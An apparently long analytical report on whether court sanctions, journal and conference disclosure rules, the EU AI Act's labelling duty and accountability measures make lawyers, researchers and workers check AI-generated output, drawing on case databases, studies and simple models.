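Court sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing AI output they haven't checked. They may have made some lawyers more careful, but nobody has measured how many.

If the risk of being caught can make anyone check AI output, it should work on lawyers. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document for a US federal court certifies that its claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. Unlike most readers of an ordinary office report, the opposing lawyer has good reason to look for mistakes, and can look up every citation. Judges name the lawyers they punish in decisions that clients and colleagues can read.

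A lawyer who sincerely believes that an invented case is real can still break Rule 11. Since 1983, judges applying the rule have generally asked whether the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry, not whether the lawyer acted in bad faith (Rodriguez, 2026, *Harboring No Hallucinations*).

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight from El Salvador, and Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline for such claims. His lawyers used ChatGPT to help write their response, which cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When Avianca and the judge questioned these decisions, the lawyers vouched for them.

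The judge fined the lawyers $5,000. As Restrepo and colleagues point out, he punished them for standing by the cases after they had strong reason to doubt them, not for using ChatGPT. He also dismissed Mata's claim as too late. The appeals court had never settled whether the airline's bankruptcy could extend the deadline, so Rodriguez argues that the lawyers could have used real cases to make a credible argument.

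The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) recalls that he "naively assumed" the heavy publicity around the story would keep a lot of lawyers from making similar mistakes.

### How many cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about fabricated AI content. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). At least 1,264 of them, more than half, are from 2026, according to Demir, who cited the database in October.

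Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated content, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the suspected AI use. It doesn't count false citations that no court discussed. Some judges only gave a warning, so the total isn't a count of sanctions.

Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells US legal data, counted 1,492 US cases on 12 October, 885 from people representing themselves and 587 from lawyers. In Canada, the self-represented share is 81 per cent, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). People who represent themselves have no licence to lose, and Liu and colleagues note that many don't know AI can invent cases, so their cases are a poor test of whether sanctions make professionals check.

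The lawyers' cases have also multiplied. Vaquill counted 4 in the United States in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

### From a reminder to six figures

Penalties vary widely. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence" after false citations appeared in his client's case. One judge dissented and wanted sanctions.

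In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, the local counsel (a lawyer who handles a case locally for colleagues from elsewhere), said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

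Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 fabrications in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar, which can discipline lawyers. A Pennsylvania judge imposed more unusual penalties on two lawyers who had submitted at least eight false citations. He ordered one to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a lawyers' group as a "lesson", according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

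Some of the largest sums include the other side's legal fees. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama lawyer who had to pay more than $55,000 for the time opposing counsel spent on the fabrications. The court also recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. The largest amount Vaquill found for a US lawyer was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

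Some of the money lawyers are ordered to pay in such cases is for things other than failing to check. In June 2026, Ontario's Law Society Tribunal ordered a suspended lawyer to pay C$31,150 in costs, which Law Times reports as a Canadian record. He had represented himself and used AI to write documents that cited nonexistent cases and real but irrelevant ones. The tribunal treated this as a "significantly aggravating factor" in his conduct, so the AI errors probably account for only part of the sum.

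A lawyer's response after someone spots the error can greatly change the penalty. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error set the starting point, while candour, delay, concealment and blame-shifting often determined how severe the penalty was. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a US appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for false citations and evasive answers (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). Vaquill quotes the court as writing that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

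Some lawyers correct only the errors the other side can most easily see. In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in a brief. The opposing lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The *Couvrette* court called a similar correction a cover-up.

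Leniency toward lawyers who admit their errors gives them a reason to do so quickly, before a judge relies on the mistake. But a lawyer who expects to escape with an apology also has less to fear from filing an unchecked brief.

### How lawyers explain themselves

Lawyers who have to explain a false citation often blame someone else. 404 Media examined court records from dozens of cases for *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* and found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. Belanger (2025), in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases that ended in sanctions. The most popular excuse, according to an extract on beSpacific, was not knowing that AI had helped draft the filing. Both reviews cover selected cases, so they are better evidence of which excuses lawyers give than of how common each excuse is.

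The examples below come from 404 Media. The last column considers whether a larger penalty would have helped if the explanation were true.

| Explanation | Example | Would a larger penalty have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| **Time pressure** | An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief and didn't carefully review his paralegal's draft. | Possibly, by making him put the review ahead of other work |
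| **Delegation** | A Florida lawyer hired a freelance paralegal to draft a brief and never looked at the cases it cited. | Possibly, if he had suspected that the draft might contain invented cases |
| **Ignorance** | A South Carolina lawyer blamed haste and a "naïve understanding of the technology". | Probably not, until he learned that AI invents cases |
| **Trust in a legal product** | A Louisiana lawyer said she had mistakenly verified cases with Westlaw's AI research tool instead of its ordinary database. | Probably not, because she thought she had checked |
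| **Personal crisis** | A New York lawyer didn't check a clerk's citations after her husband died. | Probably not |

Lawyers hoping for a smaller penalty are unlikely to tell a judge that checking was boring or that the risk seemed small. One lawyer in Hawaii was more candid with 404 Media after a $100 sanction. The lawyer said that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it is only a problem if they get caught. The lawyer seemed more troubled by a news article about the case, which "doesn't help with business", than by the $100.

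Trust in a legal product is one of the more believable explanations, because such products do make errors. Courts usually don't establish which tool a lawyer used. Vaquill found one named in 117 of the US lawyer cases, and roughly 30 to 40 of those involved a product sold to lawyers. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed her AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked citations itself. It didn't check them, and non-existent cases appeared in eight court filings.

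Judges sanction the lawyer who signs the document, but the person who used AI may be a clerk or contractor. The sanction can work only if the signer then checks the draft or makes the drafter check it. One Texas lawyer told a court that he had banned AI in his office and now required a printout of every cited case, with the relevant passage marked. If he keeps to this rule, his staff will have to open the cases, though he too was trying to make a good impression.

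### Do rising numbers show that sanctions fail?

Judges and commentators often conclude from the growing number of cases that sanctions don't deter. In 2025 a federal court in Indiana wrote that earlier penalties "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent", and Rodriguez draws the same conclusion about Rule 11. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* blames the courts' uneven response.

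Sanctions haven't deterred everyone, but the number of cases doesn't show whether lawyers are checking more or less, because it also depends on how many filings AI helped write and how often courts notice the errors. Both have probably grown. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54 per cent of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work, and judges who know about *Mata* are more likely to look up an unfamiliar case.

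These invented numbers show how cases could multiply while lawyers became more careful:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Share with an unchecked fabrication | 5% | 2% |
| Filings with an unchecked fabrication | 500 | 1,200 |
| Share that a court notices | 20% | 30% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 360 |

Recorded cases more than triple, even though the share of filings with an unchecked fabrication falls by more than half. Nobody knows the real number of AI-assisted filings, so we can't calculate the real share.

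The same problem makes it hard to credit sanctions with the recent fall in cases. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which would reduce fabrications even if lawyers checked no more than before.

The latest quarters may also be incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between about 10 October and 23 November, but it then listed only 117 from the fourth quarter. So at least 33 of the additions seem to be older decisions that Charlotin added late, and he may still find more from the third quarter.

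Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is a rough way to separate the effect of sanctions from that of better AI. Better AI should reduce false citations in both groups, but only lawyers risk losing a licence. If that risk were making lawyers check more, their share of false-citation cases should fall. Lawyers accounted for about 40 per cent of US cases at the start of June, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), and 39 per cent in October, by Vaquill's count. This small difference does not suggest that the risk has had a particular effect on lawyers. However, the period is short, courts can fine both groups, and AI use may have grown faster in one group than in the other.

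The kind of error may be changing too. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the *Fletcher* court's observation that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. Lawyers may have learned to check that a case exists but still not read it, which would be a limited success for sanctions. It could equally be that newer AI systems invent fewer cases and misdescribe real ones instead.

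There seems to be no direct test of whether sanctions make lawyers check. Researchers could randomly sample filings from two similar courts, before and after one of them announced a heavy penalty, and look up the citations. They would then know what share of filings had false citations, including any that judges missed. But a fall in that share might partly reflect lawyers giving up AI rather than checking its output.

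### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity does. Larger fines may therefore do less than expected to make lawyers check AI output, though most of that research concerns offences such as theft and drunk driving, not careless legal research.

An unchecked brief has consequences for a lawyer only if it contains an error, someone notices the error, and a court decides to punish it, none of which is certain.

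Opposing lawyers do catch errors, even those of elite firms. Charlotin records that in April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised for fabricated and misquoted citations after opposing counsel pointed them out. But fake citations can also deceive judges. Rodriguez describes a California judge who was persuaded by a brief's authorities until he went to read them and discovered that they didn't exist. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order drafted by the husband's lawyer that relied on non-existent cases.

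An opponent who notices a false citation can't always get the lawyer punished. Under Rule 11, a party seeking sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the document. A lawyer who does either can't be sanctioned at that party's request. A judge can impose sanctions without a request, but some appeals courts then require proof of bad faith. Rodriguez proposes removing both the 21-day period and the bad-faith requirement when a lawyer cites fabricated cases.

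Even a court decision often leads to no recorded penalty. Of the 587 US lawyer cases that Vaquill counted, 158 had a dollar amount and 116 had a professional sanction. Some may have had both, so at least 313 cases, or 53 per cent, had neither. A few of those may have ended in a penalty later, and others had consequences outside these two categories, such as a struck brief. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* quotes Charlotin, who says some lawyers win despite the fabrications because they were right on the merits.

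The median amount in those 158 cases was $3,000. Suppose that looking up a brief's citations takes 15 minutes and the lawyer values an hour at $300. The check then costs $75, so a $3,000 penalty makes it worthwhile if the lawyer thinks the chance of incurring that penalty is above 2.5 per cent. With a $10,000 penalty, the threshold falls to 0.75 per cent. But a lawyer who believes that AI doesn't invent cases, or that an assistant has already checked the citations, will think the chance is zero and won't check, however large the penalty.

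News of a sanction may therefore help more by informing lawyers than by threatening them. Someone who reads about *Mata* learns that ChatGPT can invent a case, which is a reason to check even without a fine. This effect should fade once nearly every lawyer has heard the warning.

Some lawyers keep filing false citations even after they are caught. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, opposing counsel noticed that a lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that don't exist. The lawyer called them citation or formatting errors, then cited more. His reply brief acknowledged "a serious error" but included still more false citations. In all, he filed 23 of them, 17 after the opening brief. Such cases attract attention because they are extreme, and nobody counts the lawyers who quietly started checking after a first warning.

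Oregon's Court of Appeals has made fines more predictable by using a schedule based on the number of fabrications. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* describes a lawyer whose brief contained at least 15 false citations and nine invented quotations. The schedule called for at least $16,500, which matches $500 for each citation and $1,000 for each quotation. The court reduced the fine to $10,000 because he had adopted new checking procedures. Lawyers in Oregon still have to guess how likely the court is to find a false citation.

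## Do rules that require disclosure work?

Disclosure rules work poorly when they are only a line in a journal's instructions, and much better when every paper must contain a section on AI use. Even then, there is little evidence that they make anyone check the AI's output.

Academic publishing is the best place to test disclosure rules, because many journals and conferences have them and anyone can count the disclosures in the papers.

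### Journal policies and the authors who ignore them

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, looked up the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025 about 70 per cent had a policy, and nearly all of those allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it. Only 27 banned AI. He and Bu then used patterns of wording to estimate how much AI text appeared in 5.2 million papers. The amount of AI text grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

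That result is weak evidence about whether disclosure rules work, despite the paper's title. Authors can obey a disclosure rule and still use as much AI as they like, so AI use might not change even if every author obeyed.

Counting disclosures is a better test. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or about one in a thousand. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43 per cent by early 2025, but they estimated that about 40 papers then showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. About 70 per cent of the journals had an AI policy, and two thirds of the 76 papers were in those journals. That is roughly the share we would expect if the policies made no difference, assuming papers were spread evenly across journals.

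The real gap is probably smaller than 40 to 1. He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but many journals want a separate statement just before the references, so they may have missed some. They also didn't know when each journal introduced its policy, so some of the papers may be older than the rule. Many authors who disclosed nothing may have broken no rule. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) notes that journals increasingly exempt copyediting from disclosure, and He and Bu couldn't distinguish text AI polished from text it wrote.

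Disclosure is becoming more common. One search of Web of Science, a database of academic papers, found 1,221 papers with a visible disclosure up to August 2024. The same search a year later found 4,647, which is still far below the estimated use of AI.

Authors sometimes don't disclose their AI use because they fear being judged. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, add that policies rarely explain what to write, and that people forget what the AI did. They cite an experiment in which people wrote partly with AI and, a week later, often couldn't say which ideas had been their own. An author who fills in a disclosure at the end of a two-year project may therefore leave things out unintentionally.

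### Giving authors a place to disclose

Computer science conferences get far more disclosures than journals do. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found them in 64 per cent of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, and in 40 per cent of those accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. Computer scientists may be more open about AI than other researchers, and these papers are newer than most of those He and Bu searched. But both conferences also gave authors an obvious place to disclose. ICLR encouraged a separate section, and EMNLP asked about AI in its submission checklist. The postcard writers in Draxler and colleagues' study also credited AI much more often when they could pick it from a menu.

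ICLR went further for its 2027 conference, making the section compulsory and listing uses of AI that authors should report, such as interpreting results or helping with proofs. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* examined this section in 160 randomly chosen submissions, and none said that no AI had been used. In 98, the authors reported more than help with writing, such as AI-written code, advice on the research or experiments run by an AI agent. The year before, only 16 per cent of ICLR disclosures had mentioned code. AI use grew during that year, and the two research teams sorted the statements differently, so the new rule doesn't explain the whole difference. The comparison is still the most encouraging evidence that a rule can get people to disclose AI use.

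However, authors can fill in a disclosure section without telling readers much. In the ICLR 2026 submissions, the same three-paragraph disclosure appeared word for word in 95 papers, and overlapping authorship didn't account for the repetition. In the disclosure, the authors took full responsibility for any AI-generated text. The detector Pangram flagged the disclosure as AI-generated, so some authors had apparently used a chatbot to write it.

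Authors also tend to disclose the uses of AI that readers care about least. In a survey of 109 computer science researchers for the same paper, respondents thought disclosure most necessary when AI had generated data or proposed hypotheses, and among the least necessary when it had edited the text, which was the use authors disclosed most. While 71 per cent of respondents expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, authors did so in only 23 per cent of ICLR disclosures and 2 per cent of EMNLP ones.

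A form that asks about each stage of the work can make disclosures more complete. Ahmetoglu and colleagues asked 31 academics to write a disclosure on their own and then with such a form. The disclosures written with the form were more complete and about 20 words longer on average, and the academics felt no less comfortable with them. But a complete disclosure can still be false, because nobody else saw what the academics did.

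Castellacci and colleagues conclude that disclosure in research should be compulsory, standardised and verifiable. ICLR has managed the first two fairly well, but verifying disclosure is much harder because readers have no record of what an author typed into a chatbot.

### Do people disclose more when they share the blame?

Economists usually circulate their research as working papers before a journal publishes it. Fourie (2026) collected 56,585 of these papers for *AI and the research assistant*. The share that disclosed AI use rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five in the second half of 2026.

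Fourie also ran a detector of AI-like prose on the papers. It flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight of the papers it flagged disclosed any. Some of those mismatches are probably due to concealment or detector errors, but many arise because people used AI for tasks such as coding and data analysis, which leave no trace in a paper's prose. About four in five disclosures described such tasks. Comparisons of estimated and declared use, including He and Bu's, therefore partly compare different kinds of use.

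In Fourie's model of disclosure, authors fear being judged for using AI. One author of a paper has used it, and a disclosure doesn't identify which one. Each author suffers a harm *b*, such as guilt, if the team keeps quiet. An author whom readers know to have used AI loses *s* in reputation. If a team of *n* authors discloses, readers assign each author a 1/*n* chance of being the one who used AI, so each expects to lose *s*/*n*. If the team keeps quiet, readers still think the paper used AI with probability *r*, so each expects to lose *rs*/*n*. Each author's net gain from disclosing is therefore *b* − (*s*/*n*)(1 − *r*).

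Suppose *b* is 3, *s* is 10 and *r* is 0.4. A solo author who discloses loses 10 × 0.6 = 6 in reputation and gains only 3, so they don't disclose. In a team of three, each author loses 2, so they disclose. If *r* stays about the same, larger teams should disclose more often.

In the raw data, solo authors disclosed AI use more often than teams of any size, the opposite of what the model predicts. The gap disappeared when Fourie compared papers by the same economist and allowed for differences between fields and working-paper series. So the higher rate among solo papers probably reflects who writes alone and where they publish, rather than the effect of working alone.

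This means the results don't contradict the model, but they don't support the model either, because it still predicts that the same economist will disclose more often when writing with others. One possible reason the results don't show this is that every co-author may have to agree. If each of three authors is independently willing to disclose 70 per cent of the time, all three will agree only 34 per cent of the time, which could cancel out the benefit of sharing the blame. The estimates are also imprecise, since most of the useful variation comes from about four series. There is no good evidence yet that letting a team disclose without naming anyone makes disclosure more likely.

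### What managers learned and what analysts lost

*GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) tested disclosure inside a large consulting firm. The researchers hired two master's students with consulting experience to write four briefs for imaginary clients without AI and then revise each one with ChatGPT. Ninety-two of the firm's managers, in legal, audit and advisory roles, each rated both versions of one or two briefs. The researchers told 43 of them which version had been revised with ChatGPT.

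| | Managers not told | Managers told |
|---|---|---|
| Thought AI had helped with the ChatGPT version | 78% | 84% |
| Thought AI had helped with the version written without it | 73% | 44% |
| Extra quality points for the ChatGPT version, on a 7-point scale | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Estimated hours of work on the ChatGPT version, compared with the other | 8% more | 27% fewer |

Managers who weren't told whether a brief was written with AI could not tell the two versions apart, and most suspected AI in both. Disclosure helped mainly by reducing suspicion of work that people had done alone. But when the researchers told managers that a brief was written without AI, 44 per cent still suspected its use.

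Disclosure left the managers better informed, but it gave the analysts a reason to hide their AI use. If an analyst uses ChatGPT and doesn't say so, the manager sees a better brief and assumes it took about as long as usual. If the analyst discloses it, the manager sees a smaller improvement, which could be due to chance, and assumes the work took about a quarter less time. Analysts whose managers think they work faster may get more work or less pay for the same brief. In this experiment the managers were also wrong about the time, since the ChatGPT versions took longer because the students had first written each brief without AI.

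On average, disclosure had no clear effect on whether managers would let analysts use ChatGPT, but it did change the answers of the most worried managers. Among managers who weren't told which brief involved ChatGPT, each extra point of concern about false information and leaked client data, on a 5-point scale, lowered approval by about half a point. Among those who were told, that link disappeared. They may have felt more in control because they knew which work to inspect, although disclosure doesn't make ChatGPT's output more accurate.

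The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. A current system would write much better briefs, so analysts might have more to lose by disclosing that they used it. The sample was also small, and the drop in the quality advantage from 0.39 to 0.17 could have been due to chance, so the loss of credit for effort is the more reliable finding.

### When a duty to label backfires

A duty to label AI work can discourage people from using AI where it helps, or lead them to hide that they used it. Wu and colleagues model when this happens on content platforms. In their model, a creator without AI produces content of quality 1 at a cost of *c*. With AI, the quality is *v* and the cost falls to *δc*. Viewers value labelled AI content at a fraction *f* of its quality, which varies between creators because some audiences mind AI more than others.

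The platform keeps a share *r* of the revenue, and its detector recognises AI content with probability *β*. If it catches a creator who hid AI use, viewers reduce the content's value by a further factor *k*, and the creator pays a penalty *p*. The creator's payoffs under a disclosure rule are:

- **No AI:** (1 − *r*) − *c*
- **AI, disclosed:** (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc*
- **AI, hidden:** (1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc*

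The table below applies these formulas with the values Wu and colleagues use in their charts (*r* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5, *β* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8) and the assumption that AI halves the cost of production. A heavy penalty is one large enough that nobody hides AI use. With no rule, the platform still labels the AI content it detects.

| | No AI | AI, not disclosed | AI, disclosed | Average value to viewers |
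|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI as good as human work** | | | | |
| No rule | 40% | 60% | – | 0.89 |
| Rule without a penalty | 51% | 26% | 23% | 0.90 |
| Rule with a heavy penalty | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.94 |
| **AI 80 per cent better** | | | | |
| No rule | 0% | 100% | – | 1.26 |
| Rule without a penalty | 0% | 77% | 23% | 1.18 |
| Rule with a heavy penalty | 36% | 0% | 64% | 1.14 |

When AI is only as good as human work, a strictly enforced disclosure rule helps the platform. The creators whose viewers most dislike AI stop using it, and the average value to viewers rises. When AI is much better than human work, the same rule makes more than a third of creators give up a tool that would improve their work. If there is no penalty for hiding AI use, most creators hide it, and those who disclose are always the ones whose audiences mind AI least.

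Wu and colleagues conclude that requiring creators to disclose AI use benefits a platform only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. If AI's quality is low enough, nobody uses it, so the rule changes nothing. Creators as a group always earn less under the rule, even when the platform gains.

In the model, the quality of AI content is fixed, so a creator can't improve it by checking. The model can therefore explain why people hide AI use, but it can't predict whether a disclosure rule would make them more careful.

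### Can honesty be made cheaper?

People have less reason to hide AI use if disclosing it does them no harm. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* tested whether disclosure affects review scores by giving 150 ICLR 2027 submissions to six AI reviewers in October and November 2026. Only the AI-use statement was changed, so any consistent difference in scores had to come from the disclosure.

Disclosing ordinary help from AI did no measurable harm. Statements about help with writing, coding or research changed the average score by between −0.07 and +0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. None of these differences was statistically significant.

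Three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower scores when the authors disclosed that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Jev, a model that gives probabilities instead of written answers. Argon's penalty was the largest of the three in the form a reviewer would normally give, at about half a point when it gave only a score. All six reviewers gave lower scores, by 0.22 to 4.12 points, when the authors said AI had done everything.

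Half a point can decide whether a conference accepts a paper. The researchers simulated a conference that accepts the top 27 per cent of submissions based on one AI reviewer's assessment. When the reviewers that significantly penalised disclosure reviewed the accepted papers again, they rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of them if the papers disclosed an agent than if they did not. Authors who used an agent therefore have a reason to write that AI "assisted" them, as most of the real disclosure statements do.

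The penalty applied even though the statement about the agent also said that the authors had reviewed each step. The researchers object that the AI reviewers lowered their scores without checking the code or data. They suggest that conferences could collect AI-use statements without showing them to reviewers. That would remove the penalty, but also any chance that disclosure makes reviewers check more carefully. The researchers didn't test human reviewers, who may behave differently.

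### What disclosure can do for checking

Disclosure could help a recipient decide what to check. Australian officials found broken links in the footnotes of Deloitte's report. If they had known that AI had completed the citations, they might have looked up some of the books. The consulting managers couldn't choose which briefs to inspect more closely until someone told them which ones involved ChatGPT.

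But Yang and colleagues asked the managers for their opinions and didn't measure whether those who knew ChatGPT had been used checked the work more. A better test would plant errors in a report, tell half the readers that AI had helped write it and count how many errors each group caught. It should also include accurate reports, because readers who distrust everything from AI would waste time checking those too.

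If a manager has time to check only two of ten reports, and all ten carry a note that AI helped, the notes don't help the manager choose which two to check. They would help only if each note described what the AI did.

Even a detailed disclosure may not show whether a person checked the output. Fourie discloses that Gemini 4 Argon drafted the text of the economics paper, Claude Fable edited it, and GPT-6 Astra helped with code and checking documents. This is much more informative than most disclosures, but Fourie doesn't say which parts he checked, though that isn't evidence that he skipped anything.

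*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* proposes a template with space for authors to explain how they checked the AI's work, for example by having two authors test its code. But authors could copy such an explanation as easily as they copied the same disclosure into 95 papers, unless someone occasionally asks to see the tests.

### The EU's choice between labelling and checking

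The European Union's AI Act lets publishers avoid an AI label by checking the text. Under Article 50(4), people and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. They are exempt if the text has been through "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act also makes a narrow exception for law enforcement.

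According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty began on 2 August 2026 and doesn't apply to text generated before then. Some AI developers had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output, but publishers had no extension. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the article count a text as reviewed only if someone with relevant knowledge has deliberately examined its substance and, at a minimum, checked its facts. Correcting the grammar, having another AI system review the text or approving it after a quick look isn't enough. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher must also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

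This standard is much stricter than "reviewed by a human" usually implies. For example, a review that didn't check whether the books cited in Deloitte's footnotes existed would not qualify for the exemption.

The rule covers little of what people hand over at work. The European Commission excludes internal company documents, professional correspondence and a consultant's compliance advice to a client, but includes newspaper summaries, public safety warnings and investor reports on a listed company's website. A consultant's report that a government later publishes, as Australia did with Deloitte's, is less clear-cut. The analyst's contract summary is clearly outside the rule, because only her manager and colleagues will read it.

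For text within its scope, the rule gives publishers a reason to check, because checking lets them avoid a label that readers dislike. If a publisher expects a label to cost €80 in lost readers and a proper fact-check costs €50, it is better off checking. If the fact-check costs €200, it is better off accepting the label, and readers at least learn that AI produced the text. As readers get used to AI, the label will cost publishers less, and they will have less reason to check.

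A publisher can also skip both the check and the label and hope that nobody finds out. Readers can't tell whether anyone has checked an unlabelled text, so the exemption depends on regulators asking for evidence of the review. A voluntary code of practice that the Commission released in June may make that easier (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)). Signatories promise to have a policy for human review before publication, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. But a publisher can have such a policy without following it, and the guidelines accept only a review that someone has actually done.

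## What makes people check?

People check AI output more when checking is quick, when they know how and when they expect to have to explain their work. Telling them that they are responsible, or having them sign a statement, probably does less. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, surveys and models. No experiment seems to have put real employees under different rules and then measured what they checked.

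### Having to answer for the result

Psychologists were studying over-reliance on machines long before chatbots existed, often in flight simulators. They call it automation bias when people miss problems that an automated aid fails to report, or follow its wrong advice even though better information is available.

In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft and gave half of them an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew that their other instruments were always right. Doubting the aid wasn't enough to make them check every instruction, since on average they guessed that about 82 per cent of its instructions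 were right, when the true figure was 94.

Accountability can reduce these errors. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a flight simulation made fewer such errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment in which 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their results.

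The effect is less reliable outside student samples. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held professional pilots accountable on some airline-style simulator flights and found no significant improvement. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may also have so much to answer for already that an experimenter can't add much.

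Reminding people that they are responsible for a decision seems especially weak as a way to make them check AI output. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people shortlisted job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those who read that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more than a control group did, but those who read that they were responsible for the decision did not. People who checked more also tended to pick more suitable applicants. Warnings about errors have limits too, since Deloitte said that its whole project team had received training in the weaknesses of generative AI.

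Some experiments may underestimate how much people check, because the participants had no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found weaker evidence or none. The survey attributes this largely to incentives, but the experts also knew more, so they could more easily spot a bad recommendation.

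Workers in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses similarly said in interviews for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) that they checked AI output especially when someone outside the business might ask "where did this come from?" and they would have to defend it. The AI tools often gave them plausible claims without supporting evidence, so they had to find it themselves.

Accountability can also backfire, because people may try to please whoever judges them. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating someone else's preferences can lead to worse decisions. An employee whose manager mainly wants speed will work fast. What the manager asks about therefore matters more than whether the employee is held responsible. In the supplier contract example, the manager could pick one date from each summary and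 ask the analyst which clause it came from. That takes him a minute, and she will struggle to answer if she never opened the contract.

### Honesty statements

Institutions often try to create accountability with a signature. The best-known evidence for this was a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, which reported that people filled in forms more honestly when they signed an honesty statement at the top instead of the bottom. Government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 a team that included the original researchers found no such effect in six new studies with almost 5,800 participants. A year later, the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the data in the 2012 paper's largest experiment, in which car insurance customers reported their mileage. The journal then retracted the paper.

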